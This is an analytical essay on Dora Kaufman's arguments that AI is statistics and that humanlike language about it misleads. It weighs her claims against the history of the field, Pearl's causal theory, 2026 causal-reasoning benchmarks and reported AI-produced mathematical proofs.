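# Dora Kaufman on AI hype and the language of thinking machines

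## Who Dora Kaufman is and what she argues

Dora Kaufman is a professor at the Pontifical Catholic University of São Paulo (PUC-SP) who writes about artificial intelligence for the Brazilian business press. She focuses on the gap between what AI systems do and what people say about them. She thinks public talk about AI suffers badly from anthropomorphism and hype, and she blames alarmists as much as salesmen. Anthropomorphism means describing a machine as if it had human traits such as thought, feeling or intention. Hype means public claims about a technology that go beyond what anyone has shown it to do.

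Kaufman came to AI from communication studies. Wilson Center's *Dora Kaufman*, a short biography from the Washington research institute that has hosted her as a speaker, lists a doctorate in digital media from the University of São Paulo, with a research stay at Paris-Sorbonne. She then held postdoctoral posts at COPPE, the engineering graduate institute of the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro, and at PUC-SP, where she now teaches in a program on the technologies of intelligence and digital design. She writes a column for the business magazine *Época Negócios* and opinion articles for the financial daily *Valor Econômico*. Her two books on AI are *A inteligência artificial irá suplantar a inteligência humana?* ("Will artificial intelligence surpass human intelligence?") and *Desmistificando a inteligência artificial* ("Demystifying artificial intelligence"). In late October 2026, Meio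 & Mensagem's *Falas WW #64* (2026), from the advertising trade press, featured her on what AI does to art and advertising.

Kaufman explains and criticizes the technical literature more than she adds to it. For her technical claims she usually relies on others, most heavily the computer scientist Judea Pearl, so those claims are only as reliable and up to date as her sources.

### The position in four claims

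Kaufman makes her argument most fully in "Entre utopias, distopias e o que realmente importa" ("Between utopias, dystopias and what really matters"), an essay in a special AI issue of Stanford Social Innovation Review Brasil (2025). The essay rests on four claims, all of which she has since repeated in newspaper articles.

Kaufman's most basic claim is that today's AI is statistics learned from data. She writes in the essay that algorithms find patterns but cannot determine what they mean, because they operate in a "mathworld" with no understanding of the real one. They therefore cannot distinguish a useful regularity from a coincidence. In *Barreiras reais para a adoção plena da IA*, a February article in *Valor*, Kaufman (2026) also describes the dominant models as fundamentally pattern-recognition mechanisms, though she grants that they perform impressively on specific tasks. She then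 concludes that such systems cannot reason about causes, which is a bigger and more disputable claim.

Kaufman also objects to the language used about AI, starting with the name of the field. The term "artificial intelligence" invites comparison with biological intelligence and, she thinks, confuses more than it clarifies. She adds that companies under heavy competitive pressure exploit the ambiguity because it keeps users engaged.

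She also holds that enthusiasts and alarmists both exaggerate. She regards existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential, as speculation about future systems. The enthusiasts she has in mind include executives who launch AI projects for the headlines, and economists and vendors who forecast growth. She questions those forecasts in *A IA não está entregando produtividade* (2026) ("AI is not delivering productivity"). But she does not dismiss AI, and in the February article she calls it the most powerful technology of the day.

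The remedy she proposes is AI literacy (*letramento* in Portuguese), the ability to understand, use and judge AI systems. In *Liderança na era da IA*, Kaufman (2026) wants employees to have enough of it to supervise the systems they work with. She wants senior managers to understand in particular that older software follows fixed rules, whereas AI output is probabilistic and therefore uncertain.

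These claims share a worry about delegation. In the Stanford Social Innovation Review Brasil essay, Kaufman follows unnamed specialists in writing that the present danger is the mistaken belief that AI has overtaken human intelligence, since people who believe it hand over critical decisions without thinking. She argues that AI should be a partner to human experts, not a substitute for them. On this view, the choice of words has practical consequences, because a doctor or manager who thinks the system has understood the case has less reason to check its answer.

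Kaufman tends to present the four claims together, but a reader can accept some without the others, and evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the rest. Someone can accept that AI is statistics and still think it very dangerous, because a system can do damage in the world without understanding it. Someone can also agree that words like "thinks" mislead people and still expect the machines to become extremely capable. Kaufman herself gives an argument for the second combination. Her essay opens with the physicist Richard Feynman's remark that airplanes do not fly the way birds do, and she concludes from it that machines need not copy people to be useful.

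Kaufman doubts extinction scenarios, but she still worries about AI. The longest argument in her essay concerns democracy. She writes that citizens can disagree about policy but need some agreement on facts, which she thinks personalized feeds and convincing fakes erode. She also notes that people with biases collect and label the data, and that companies usually design the systems to maximize profit. Much therefore depends on who controls AI. She adopts the historian Melvin Kranzberg's first law of technology, that technology is neither good nor bad, nor is it neutral. On regulation, she describes the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge set out in 1980. A technology's effects become clear only once it is in wide use, and by then it is hard to control.

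### Neural networks, correlations and language models

To judge the claim that AI is statistics, one needs to know roughly what happens inside these systems. Most of the ones Kaufman discusses are neural networks. A neural network is a program whose many adjustable numbers come from training on data; nobody writes them by hand. It consists of simple units in layers. Each unit takes in some numbers x₁, x₂ and so on, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function f:

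output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

The weights w and the constant b are the adjustable numbers. In an image system, the first inputs are the brightness values of the pixels, and later layers combine the outputs of earlier ones. In *Generative artificial intelligence as humans' fourth narcissistic wound* (2024), Lucia Santaella and Kaufman, colleagues at PUC-SP, use the example of a red car to illustrate why programmers gave up on writing the rules themselves. At night the car's pixels come close to black, and its outline changes with the angle of view, so no short list of instructions covers all the cases. A network with many layers handles this variation by building complicated features out of simpler ones.

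Training sets the weights by trial and correction. The smallest possible network has a single weight w and outputs w × x. If w starts at 1 and the right output for the input 2 is 6, the network outputs 2, which is 4 too low. The usual method measures the squared error, works out how a small change in w would affect it, and shifts w in the direction that reduces it. With a step size of 0.05, w goes from 1 to 1.8 and the output from 2 to 3.6. Another round brings w to 2.28 and the output to 4.56. After enough rounds, w settles at 3 without a programmer typing in that number. Large networks are trained the same way, with billions of weights and enormous numbers of examples.

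On Kaufman's account, the weights end up capturing correlation, the statistical tendency of two things to occur together, whatever the reason. A shop sells more sunscreen in the weeks when it sells more cold drinks. Hot weather drives both, so neither product causes sales of the other, but the shop could still predict one from the other quite well. People who say "mere correlation" often miss Santaella and Kaufman's point that humans tend to notice only the strongest correlations, while a deep network also picks up many weak ones. Together, these weak correlations can make a significant difference to the network's accuracy.

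A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, is a neural network trained on text to predict the next token, which may be a word or part of one. The network uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The program picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Because of this randomness, the same request can produce a different essay each time.

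Santaella and Kaufman's account, which follows the physicist Stephen Wolfram, is mostly correct but gets two details wrong. They write that the model accesses billions of pages and then estimates the next word. The model uses those pages during training, but afterwards it has only its weights to work with, unless someone has connected it to a search tool. They also write that the model chooses the token with the highest weight, but weights belong to the connections in the network. The weights stay fixed while the network computes new probabilities for the tokens in response to each new text. This matters because a program that looked up word frequencies in stored pages would be "pure statistics" in the everyday sense. A network that must compress billions of pages into a fixed set of numbers may need something more elaborate inside.

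Developers usually train a language model in a second stage to answer questions and do tasks. They use example answers, people's ratings and problems with checkable results, such as code that has to run. After this training, the model no longer simply imitates the text it first saw.

"Statistics learned from data" fairly describes where a model's numbers come from, but it leaves open what a system with those numbers can do. Similarly, knowing that natural selection produced the crow's brain doesn't settle whether crows can count; someone has to test them. Kaufman often writes as if knowing where language models come from were enough to tell us what they can do, without testing them.

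### What counts as AI

Kaufman acknowledges that if neural networks are statistics, it is hard to say where statistics ends and AI begins. The essay sets out thirteen definitions of AI from textbooks, governments and research institutes, and she finds most of them vague. They rest on the word "intelligence", which has no agreed meaning, and they barely separate AI from ordinary statistical models. In their textbook, for instance, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig sort earlier definitions by whether they concern thought or behavior, and by whether they measure success against humans or against an ideal of rationality. Kaufman says this vagueness is tolerable for developers but not for legislators or judges.

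Kaufman proposes defining AI by task rather than by technique. A system counts as AI when it takes over actions that would otherwise require a human decision. This is sensible for lawmaking, where the harm usually comes from the decision, though it would also cover some quite simple programs. The list of techniques she cites as the European AI Act's definition is out of date. It comes from the 2021 draft, and legislators dropped it before they adopted the law in 2024. The final definition depends on a system's capacity to infer outputs from its inputs.

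If the task defines AI, as Kaufman proposes, then AI need not be statistical. Her first claim, that "AI is statistics", then describes only the systems of a given year and could be misleading about later ones. Kaufman seems to accept this, since she usually writes of "current" systems.

### The 2022 book

She was making this argument well before most people had used a chatbot. *Desmistificando a inteligência artificial*, published by Autêntica in 2022, collects short columns she wrote between 2019 and 2022. Its contents page lists seventy columns in twelve parts, a preface by Fabio Gagliardi Cozman, an afterword by Davi Geiger and a glossary.

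About ten of the seventy titles concern how AI compares with human beings or how people picture it. The opening part, on fundamentals, includes "Are machines intelligent?" The part on covid-19 ends with "Artificial intelligence is not intelligent, it is pure statistics", and the part on climate includes "Artificial intelligence is neither intelligent nor artificial". A column on anthropomorphism comes later, and "Overvaluation and demonization of artificial intelligence" appears near the end. Her return to the theme under such different headings suggests that it was a settled conviction by then. However, only the titles of these columns are readily available, and they don't show what she argued or what examples she used.

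The other sixty or so titles show that Kaufman's criticism extends beyond vocabulary. Three mention facial recognition, and others deal with jobs, gender gaps in data, the power of the big technology companies and the energy use of algorithms. She argues in the title of one column on regulation that self-regulation has failed and the job now falls to government.

Suaiden (2022) reviewed the book in *KAUFMAN, Dora. Desmistificando a inteligência artificial*, a two-page piece in an information science journal whose one-line abstract gives no verdict. In the abstract of *AI, human skills and the "feared" ethics*, Magalhães (2025) credits Kaufman with taking apart exaggerated fears and with insisting that the humanities as well as the exact sciences have a part in understanding AI. According to Magalhães, the book's central argument is that AI has no intelligence of its own, only an advanced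 statistical ability to identify patterns and optimize processes. She mentions no faults in the abstract. Suaiden is an information scientist and Magalhães was a master's student in communication, so neither review is a specialist's check of the technical content.

The book's content is now dated. Suaiden's review appeared in August 2022, three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30. One title in the book mentions a therapeutic chatbot, and none mentions a language model. Kaufman has since applied the same thesis to language models. In her February 2026 article, she grants that they excel at predicting sequences of words but denies that they understand the world those words describe.

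## Why she objects to humanlike descriptions of AI

Kaufman thinks describing AI in humanlike terms leads people to expect humanlike abilities from it, and then to hand over decisions they should make themselves. She traces the problem back to the field's name, "artificial intelligence". This is probably the easiest of her claims to sympathize with, but it is hard to test.

### Where the name came from

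In her Stanford Social Innovation Review Brasil essay, Kaufman traces the term "artificial intelligence" to the 1956 event that founded the field. Its organizer, Dartmouth College professor John McCarthy, had first used the phrase "automata studies". Kaufman says that phrase drew little attention, so he switched to one that invited comparison with people and made the field more attractive.

The date is a year late. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955), dated August 31, 1955, already used the term. It proposed a two-month study by ten people.

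The evidence on McCarthy's motive is mixed. According to the encyclopedia article *Dartmouth workshop*, he asked the Rockefeller Foundation for money in early 1955, and the official he met was unsure the foundation would fund such a visionary project. That gave him good reason to want a striking name. But the article also says he did not want to accept Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, as a guru or have to argue with him. McCarthy's own recollections don't settle much. In *The Dartmouth Conference* (1987), he warned that he was relying on memory, that he had looked at no documents, and that a proper account would need a historian.

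The comparison with people was the research program itself. The proposers conjectured that any feature of intelligence can be "so precisely described that a machine can be made to simulate it". They wanted machines to use language, form concepts and solve problems "now reserved for humans". They would have pursued the same goal under the title "automata studies". That duller name might have confused the public less, but the one they chose described their ambition accurately. McCarthy noted in 1987 that ideas about thinking machines were old, and he began his list of their origins with religious stories of gods making man.

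Kaufman also charges that the industry exploits the ambiguity to keep users engaged, but she gives no example. *Confusões e dilemas da antropomorfização das inteligências artificiais* ("Confusions and dilemmas of anthropomorphizing artificial intelligences"; Röhe and Santaella, 2023) mentions one that fits. Customers of the chatbot service Replika can pay a fee to have a romantic relationship with the software, so the company is selling the humanlike impression itself.

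### Defining AI by the task

Kaufman proposes defining AI by the human decisions it replaces, but this still compares the machine with a person, since applying the definition requires asking what a person would have had to decide. She adds that such decisions generally draw on "intelligence", however one understands it, though she criticizes that word in other people's definitions. Her definition is also close to some that she quotes. Ray Kurzweil wrote in 1990 of machines performing functions that require intelligence when people perform them. The British government referred to tasks that would otherwise require human intelligence, a definition Kaufman finds too general.

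Her definition is useful because it changes what people compare. A bank that says its software replaces a loan officer's decision is telling customers about the decision, not about what happens inside the software. Customers can then ask who is responsible for a wrongly refused loan without first settling whether software thinks.

The definition fits awkwardly with her advice that AI should be a partner to experts. On a strict reading, a diagnostic program that only advises a doctor doesn't replace any decisions, so it would not count as AI. "Partner" is also a rather humanlike word for software.

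### How ChatGPT picks its words

Kaufman's main example of a misleadingly humanlike machine is ChatGPT, which she discusses at length in the 2024 article with Lucia Santaella. They argue that a system can sound like a person while doing something quite different from what a person does. For example, suppose a model has received the text "The doctor listened to the patient's" and, for simplicity, has a vocabulary of only four tokens. The network might compute the probabilities in the second column, which are made up for this example.

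| Next token | Probability | At temperature 0.5 | At temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| heart | 50% | 72% | 37% |
| chest | 25% | 18% | 26% |
| story | 15% | 7% | 20% |
| lungs | 10% | 3% | 17% |

A program that always takes the top token writes "heart" every time. A program that samples draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so it writes "heart" in about half of its runs and "story" in about 15 out of 100. Developers can tune the randomness with a number T, the temperature. The program raises each probability p to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

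new pᵢ = pᵢ^(1/T) / (p₁^(1/T) + p₂^(1/T) + …)

A low temperature favors the top token even more, and a high one gives the others a better chance. As T approaches zero, the probability of choosing the top token approaches one.

Each choice also affects the ones that follow. After "story" the text will probably describe what the patient said, and after "heart" it may mention a stethoscope. Small differences add up quickly. If each token in a ten-token passage had a 50% chance, the probability of drawing the same passage again would be 0.5¹⁰, or about one in a thousand.

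Santaella and Kaufman get this step slightly wrong. They write that the chatbot picks the top-ranked word, which they say makes its prose flat, but also that randomness produces a different essay each time. A program that always picked the top-ranked word would write practically the same essay each time. Wolfram, their source, says that always picking the top-ranked word makes prose flat, and gives this as a reason to sometimes pick lower-ranked ones.

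Santaella and Kaufman also misdescribe the Transformer, the network design that Google researchers introduced in 2017 and on which OpenAI built ChatGPT. They write that its distinctive feature is training on dialogues, which lets it capture the flow of a conversation. Its distinctive feature is actually attention, a calculation that sets how much each token in the text should contribute to the processing of another. In the example above, "listened" and "patient's" would probably count for more than "The". Attention doesn't require dialogue, and Google first used the Transformer for translation, as Santaella and Kaufman note.

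The correction helps Kaufman's case. The conversational manner comes mostly from later training on example answers and people's ratings, which developers choose. They could have trained the same network to answer in the style of a reference book. If conversation were built into the Transformer, they could hardly have avoided making a machine that chats like a person.

### "Built to persuade"

Santaella and Kaufman write that developers train such models to persuade people that they are talking to something like a human being, to the point where users may believe the machine has feelings. They borrow a phrase from the journalist Ezra Klein, who expected chatbots to become friends for the lonely and assistants for the tormented. They write that generative AI could have seemed alien to people but comes across as "too human".

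They put this down to the quality of the prose. ChatGPT's grammar is nearly perfect, its word choice is suitable and its sentences follow on from one another. Apart from the occasional absurd error, only a specialist can judge whether the content is any good, so an average reader finds the text dangerously convincing. This is a good argument, because fluent use of medical or legal language by a person is a fairly reliable sign of training that readers are used to relying on, whereas a chatbot writes fluently whether or not the content is right.

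"Built to persuade" is too strong a description of the training, however. Next-token training teaches a network to predict text accurately, not to persuade. When people rate the answers, a model could still become persuasive without anyone planning it, since a rater who cannot check a claim may prefer the more confident version.

This argument also differs from Kaufman's complaint about vocabulary, because the danger comes from how the machine writes and would remain even if every journalist and salesman stopped using the word "thinks". Better descriptions might make readers more cautious, but wrong answers would look just as polished.

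Santaella and Kaufman object to humanlike descriptions when these hide the people involved. They reject a claim by the historian Yuval Noah Harari and two co-authors that AI, having mastered language, can now hack the operating system of civilization. They argue that this credits AI with an autonomy it lacks, because a chatbot does nothing until a person starts it. That was fair for the ChatGPT of 2023, but it is less reassuring now that one instruction can set off a long series of actions. Their example from art still holds. Jason Allen won a Colorado competition with a picture he made using the image generator Midjourney, which took him more than 80 hours and 900 versions. Saying that "an AI won the prize" leaves out his work. Kaufman has remained interested in such cases, and authorship was among her topics when Meio & Mensagem featured her.

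### The fourth narcissistic wound

Most of the rest of the 2024 article is about why ChatGPT caused such an uproar. Santaella and Kaufman take their explanation from Sigmund Freud, who argued in 1917 that science had dealt three blows to humanity's self-love. Copernicus showed that the Earth is not the center of the universe, and Darwin showed that humans descend from other animals. Freud counted psychoanalysis as the third blow, because it taught that people do not fully control even their own minds. He thought people resisted such ideas more for emotional than for intellectual reasons.

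The historian Bruce Mazlish added a fourth blow to Freud's list in 1993. He described Freud's blows as removing false "discontinuities" between humans and the rest of nature, and he argued that the supposed discontinuity between humans and their machines was equally false. Santaella and Kaufman apply this to ChatGPT. Industrial machines extended human muscle, and cameras and television extended the senses, but people could still regard language as theirs alone. They think this would also explain why image generators drew less reaction a few months earlier, since those programs mainly threatened people who make pictures for a living, while language is an ability everyone has.

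The account is suggestive, but they offer it as a hypothesis and don't test it against simpler ones. People had practical reasons to be alarmed in 2023, and the article mentions several, including lost jobs, fake images and artists' complaints that companies had used their work without permission. ChatGPT was also free and easy to try, which may be enough to explain why it got more attention than the image generators.

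Near the end of their article, Kaufman and Santaella observe that many people call the name "artificial intelligence" a mistake because AI is not intelligent. They complain that these critics rarely explain what they mean by intelligence, and say the critics' certainty looks like a defense of human self-esteem. By that standard, the criticism also applies to Kaufman, who titled one of the columns in her 2022 book "Artificial intelligence is not intelligent, it is pure statistics" and was again criticizing the name in 2025.

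One way to resolve this is to say that AI may have some kind of intelligence but not the human kind, which would fit the Feynman remark about airplanes and birds in Kaufman's 2025 essay. Santaella certainly holds a similar view. She and Röhe argue that people who cannot recognize a nonhuman form of intelligence either call AI a stupid parrot or expect human reactions from it. Since Santaella makes this point without Kaufman, the passage in the joint article may reflect Santaella's views more than Kaufman's. The Freudian diagnosis is also a weak argument, because people whose wounded pride leads them to deny that machines are intelligent may still be right.

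### Changing the vocabulary

Kaufman criticizes humanlike language but doesn't offer a full replacement for it. The linguist Anabela Barreiro has drawn one up for Portuguese. In *Quando as Máquinas "Pensam"* ("When machines 'think'"), Barreiro (2026) collected humanlike expressions by hand from research papers, technical documentation and popular texts on language technology, and proposed substitutes that describe the computation. Here are some of them in English.

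| Usual expression | Barreiro's replacement |
|---|---|
| the model understands | the model identifies patterns in the text |
| the system learns | the model adjusts parameters during training |
| the model decides | the system selects the output with the highest probability |
| the AI reasons | the system applies statistical inference |
| the model knows | the model encodes regularities in the training data |
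| the AI hallucinates | the model generates output not grounded in the data |

Barreiro expects the usual expressions to make people misunderstand how the systems work, accept answers without checking them, and lose track of who is responsible when "the machine" makes a bad decision. The second harm is essentially Kaufman's worry about delegation, but Barreiro cites earlier literature for it and ran no experiment of her own. Her survey of texts is exploratory, with no systematic sampling, and doesn't measure how readers respond. A direct test would show two groups the same chatbot answers, some of them wrong, and tell one group that the model "understands" questions and the other that it "identifies patterns". If Barreiro and Kaufman are right, the first group should accept more of the wrong answers.

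The point about responsibility depends less on psychology. Röhe and Santaella describe an image-labeling program that tagged photos of Black people as gorillas and, after the "correction", no longer recognized gorillas. Drawing partly on a 2023 article by Kaufman and two colleagues, they trace such failures to unrepresentative data and to prejudices that predate the software. In their view, calling the program racist treats it as having a moral conscience, when people chose the data and decided on the repair.

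Some of Barreiro's replacements are clear improvements. "Hallucinates" suggests a disturbance of perception, but a chatbot that invents a court case has not misperceived anything. Others are less accurate than they look. A program that samples does not always select the output with the highest probability, and in the doctor example it picks something other than "heart" half the time. "Identifies patterns in the text" is true of every answer a model gives, good or bad, so it doesn't explain what went wrong in a bad one.

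Everyday mental words often help people predict what a system will do, and this is the main reason for keeping them. Suppose someone asks a chatbot about banks and gets an answer about rivers. Thinking "It thinks I mean a riverbank" lets them predict that the next answer will also be about rivers, and that one clarifying sentence will fix the problem. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this way of predicting behavior the intentional stance. Someone playing against a chess program assumes that it wants to win and knows its queen is under attack, because working out its next move from the code would take far too long. McCarthy was later willing to ascribe beliefs about the temperature even to a thermostat.

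Röhe and Santaella come close to this position when they write that what matters is that generative AI responds as if it understood. They distinguish purpose, or action directed at an end, from intentionality, which they think requires consciousness. On their account, AI has purposes, as even simple animals do, but no intentions, so it can produce falsehoods without lying. Someone who accepts this distinction could say that a program "is trying to" finish a task but would avoid saying that it "wants to please" anyone.

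Describing a machine in human terms causes trouble when it leads people to expect humanlike behavior that the machine doesn't show. A person who apologizes for an error will usually try not to repeat it, but a chatbot can apologize and make the same error in the next conversation because its weights have not changed. Saying that a program "understood the case" is risky for the same reason. A doctor who says this of a colleague expects the colleague to notice if an important test result is missing. Before saying it of a program, hospital staff could leave a result out of some practice cases and see whether the program requests it.

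## Her claim that AI finds patterns but cannot reason

Kaufman objects to words like "thinks" largely because she believes that AI finds patterns and that finding patterns is not reasoning. Researchers can test this claim more easily than her complaint about vocabulary, and much of the best evidence dates from 2026.

In her Stanford Social Innovation Review Brasil essay, Kaufman starts from the premise that every decision involves reasoning. Human reasoning, she writes, requires searching through possible courses of action, forming hypotheses, comparing scenarios and working out causes. She argues that neural networks establish only correlations, so they lack causal reasoning (working out what produces an effect and what would happen if someone changed something) and counterfactuals (statements about what would have happened had things been different). She concludes that the networks do not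 emulate human reasoning, and adds that they cannot answer questions that break the rules of their training.

In her February 2026 article, Kaufman applies the argument to business. An executive may want to know how cutting a price by 10%, or launching a product in March instead of October, would affect the profit margin. Kaufman argues that current AI answers such questions from historical patterns and does not build alternative scenarios from cause and effect. The worry is reasonable, because past patterns can mislead. If a shop has usually cut prices when demand was weak, it will have records of low prices alongside low sales. A program that only extrapolated from those records might advise against a discount that would have helped.

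### Pearl's three levels

Kaufman takes this argument from Judea Pearl, who won the Turing Award and developed a mathematics of cause and effect. Pearl sorts questions into three levels, which he illustrates with smoking in *Turing Award Winner*, a long interview from The Peterman Post. Questions of association are about what an observer can predict from watching, such as how long heavy smokers tend to live. Questions of intervention are about what would happen if, for example, someone forced you to smoke five packs a day. Counterfactual questions are about how a known outcome might have been different, such as whether an 80-year-old smoker who is still alert would be as alert had he never smoked. His survival is already evidence about his body. According to Pearl, answering a question at one level requires information or assumptions from that level or a higher one.

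Kaufman writes that data may show that patients who took a drug recovered faster than those who did not, but the data do not reveal the cause. In a hypothetical case, if doctors gave the drug mostly to patients with mild illness, and 90% of mild cases and 30% of severe ones recovered with or without it, the treated group could have a higher recovery rate even though the drug made no difference to whether patients recovered.

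| | Mild cases (recovered) | Severe cases (recovered) | All recoveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 patients who took the drug | 80 (72) | 20 (6) | 78% |
| 100 patients who did not | 20 (18) | 80 (24) | 42% |

The drug does nothing, yet takers recover far more often. The whole gap of 36 percentage points comes from severity, which affects both who gets the drug and who recovers. Statisticians call such a factor a confounder. To find the drug's effect, one has to work out how many patients would recover if everyone took it. Half of the 200 patients are mild cases, so:

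P(recovery | drug) = 0.78

P(recovery | do(drug)) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.60

Pearl's "do" distinguishes giving people the drug from observing those who happened to take it. The same sum for patients without the drug also gives 0.60, so the effect is zero.

Even a perfect experiment can leave counterfactual questions open. If 60% of patients in a randomized trial recover with a drug and 60% recover without it, the drug might do nothing. Or it might be that 40% of patients recover either way, 20% only with the drug, 20% only without it, and 20% not at all. The trial results would be the same. In the first case, a patient who took the drug and recovered would have recovered anyway. In the second, there is a one-in-three chance that she recovered because of the drug.

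Under this scheme, Kaufman's question about cutting a price by 10% is about an intervention, though she calls it counterfactual. A counterfactual question would be whether last year's margin would have been higher at a lower price. The difference matters in practice because a company can answer Kaufman's question by trying the discount in some of its shops.

Kaufman's drug example is right about data but does not prove her claim about AI. A person who saw only the figures 78% and 42% could not tell what the drug did either. Knowing that severity matters helps, and a language model can learn that from medical texts.

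### Causes learned from text

Pearl came to see the importance of text. Kaufman's quotations from him come from *The Book of Why*, which he and the science journalist Dana Mackenzie published in 2018, four years before ChatGPT. In a Quanta Magazine interview, *To Build Truly Intelligent Machines, Teach Them Cause and Effect* (2018), he expected causal reasoning to give machines human-level intelligence and thought they needed a causal framework before they could ask counterfactual questions.

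Five years later, in *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*, Mackenzie (2023) asked Pearl whether AI was still stuck at the first level. Pearl replied that the restrictions "do not hold anymore", because text may contain information from the second and third levels. A report of a clinical trial, for example, gives the result of an intervention.

Pearl had tried ChatGPT on a puzzle from the book in which a captain signals, two riflemen fire and a prisoner dies. He asked whether the prisoner would have lived if the first rifleman had not fired. The chatbot began with remarks about the dangers of shooting people. After some prompting, it explained correctly that the second rifleman's shot would have killed the prisoner anyway, and Pearl gave the answer an A+. He still denied that ChatGPT had a causal model, and predicted that it would need the same coaching on any new problem with the same structure.

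In the interview with The Peterman Post, Pearl says language models do not violate his rule after all, because they learn from causal accounts people have written and so have information from the higher levels. He thinks they would have the same difficulty as anyone else if they were given only raw data. He calls the way they summarize human knowledge a mystery. Wu and Yu go further in *Large Language Models and the Ladder of Causation*. They consider models like GPT-4 a refutation of Pearl's criticism of AI, though they still think it is worth giving AI systems a separate engine for causal inference.

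Kaufman published her essay two years after Mackenzie's interview but cites only Pearl's earlier view. This weakens her argument because Pearl revised the inference from "learns correlations" to "cannot handle causes".

### Tests on invented causal systems

A model could still repeat causal claims without being able to work out a new one. *CausalFlip* (2026) warns that models can often score well on older tests by using associations between words. For instance, a model trained on thousands of articles about smoking and cancer may need little reasoning to answer a question about them. Newer tests therefore use invented causal systems.

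Leban, Saarinen and Sun (2026), in *CausalDS*, generated such systems by computer, each with a table of data and a matching story, and wrote tasks at all three of Pearl's levels. Some questions could not be answered from the data, and a model passed those only if it declined to answer. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed 96% of the tasks that were scored pass or fail, and the next ten models passed between 67% and 81%. There were only about 34 such tasks, so small differences between models mean little. Still, Pearl's prediction that a model would need coaching on every new problem looks wrong for the best models of 2026.

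Pearl has also proposed the harder test of giving a machine raw data and some experiments to run, and seeing whether it can work as an automated scientist. *ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar test using simulations of failing production systems, such as greenhouses and data centers, each with about 25 controls. A model had 15 experiments to find the fault and recommend a fix. The researchers assigned the controls' effects at random, so models could not rely on textbook knowledge about greenhouses. To pass, a model had to achieve at least 90% of the improvement that the best fix would bring and give a largely correct account of the causes. GPT-6 Astra passed in 43% of cases, GPT-6.1 Sol in 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 17%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and all the open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, stayed below 4%.

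Both Kaufman and her critics can use these results. In one type of case, the correlation in the records pointed the wrong way, so the right fix was to move a control in the direction that seemed harmful. GPT-6 Astra found a good enough fix in 56% of those cases, which is hard to explain if it can only follow correlations. But when a system had two independent faults, its rate fell to 6%, and GPT-6.1 Sol never succeeded. (Each of these figures covers just six simulated systems, with three attempts at each.)

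Gemini's results matter more for Kaufman's executives. It correctly answered 96% of a set of simpler questions that specified what to compare, but it almost never repaired a system when it had to decide for itself what to test. A manager whose sales are falling usually has to make that decision too.

*METER* (2026) concludes that language models lack robust causal reasoning about the text they are given. Irrelevant details distract the models when they try to identify a causal relationship, and on harder questions they stray from the facts in the text. On this evidence, Kaufman would be right to say that current systems reason about causes unreliably, but "cannot" is too strong for the best ones.

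### Search and planning

Kaufman also says that neural networks lack search. Even if a network alone does not search, a system that contains one may. One of her own examples is AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 with moves that, she notes, no human player had made. AlphaGo used one neural network to suggest promising moves and another to estimate who was winning. A search procedure used both to explore possible continuations before the program chose a move. Pearl describes early game programs that similarly looked several moves ahead and then scored the resulting positions. Arthur Samuel's checkers program even learned from experience how to weight the features in the score.

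Language models can also search, in a looser sense. Developers now train "reasoning models" to write out intermediate steps before they answer. Each step becomes part of the input for the next, so a model can try an approach, find that it fails and try another.

*Da inteligência coletiva à democracia aumentada* ("From collective intelligence to augmented democracy") (Fortes and Cocco, 2026) recounts how Filip Stappers gave Claude Opus 4.6 an open mathematical problem that his friend, the computer scientist Donald Knuth, had spent several weeks on. The model restated the problem, tried simple approaches and then brute force, failed, started again and found a construction that worked. Stappers tested it and Knuth proved it correct. This is hard to describe without mentioning search and hypotheses, both of which Kaufman says AI lacks.

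The steps a model writes down may not reflect the computation inside it, so some researchers look at the network directly. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". They found that before the model began the second line, its internal activity already represented "rabbit", the word that would end it. When they suppressed this activity, the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. Because they intervened on the activity, their evidence does not rest on correlation alone. Planning a line of verse is a modest feat, but the experiment shows that a network trained to predict the next token can prepare for a word several tokens away.

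### New mathematics

Mathematical results from 2026 cast doubt on Kaufman's remark about questions that "break the rules" of training. On October 6, OpenAI released 372 results produced by AI. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) describes several in *The Mathocalypse*, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for many optimization problems, improving even slightly on a standard method's approximation is as hard as solving some notoriously hard problems exactly. Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked toward a proof for as long as he had known her. She told him that the AI's proof "invents a completely new bizarre code" (a scheme for representing information), different from either of the codes familiar from earlier work.

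In November, Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which extends a famous conjecture about the prime numbers. The proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. In the title *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) mocks a 2021 label for language models that implies they only recombine text. Aaronson (2026) reports in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that, a few days later, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the 1970s about the limits of algebraic computation. The two proofs establish different bounds.

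Whether this refutes Kaufman depends on what she means by breaking the rules. If she means that networks can only reproduce familiar patterns, a construction that struck a leading expert as bizarre is a clear counterexample. If she means that they fail when the rules themselves change, the proofs are mostly irrelevant, because the rules of logic stayed the same. On that reading, she may well be right about AlphaGo, which DeepMind trained for a single game. The proofs don't test her claim about causes either, because mathematicians don't face the hidden confounders that doctors and managers do.

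Moshkovitz's messages also partly support Kaufman's view. She found the paper "horribly written" and impossible to read without AI help, and said it cited earlier results without explaining why they applied. The day after the release, Aaronson wrote that apparently almost none of the proofs had yet been understood by a human. Kaufman argues that a doctor should not accept a recommendation without understanding the reasoning behind it. Mathematicians are better off than the doctor because a computer can check a proof that nobody understands, while no comparable check exists for a diagnosis.

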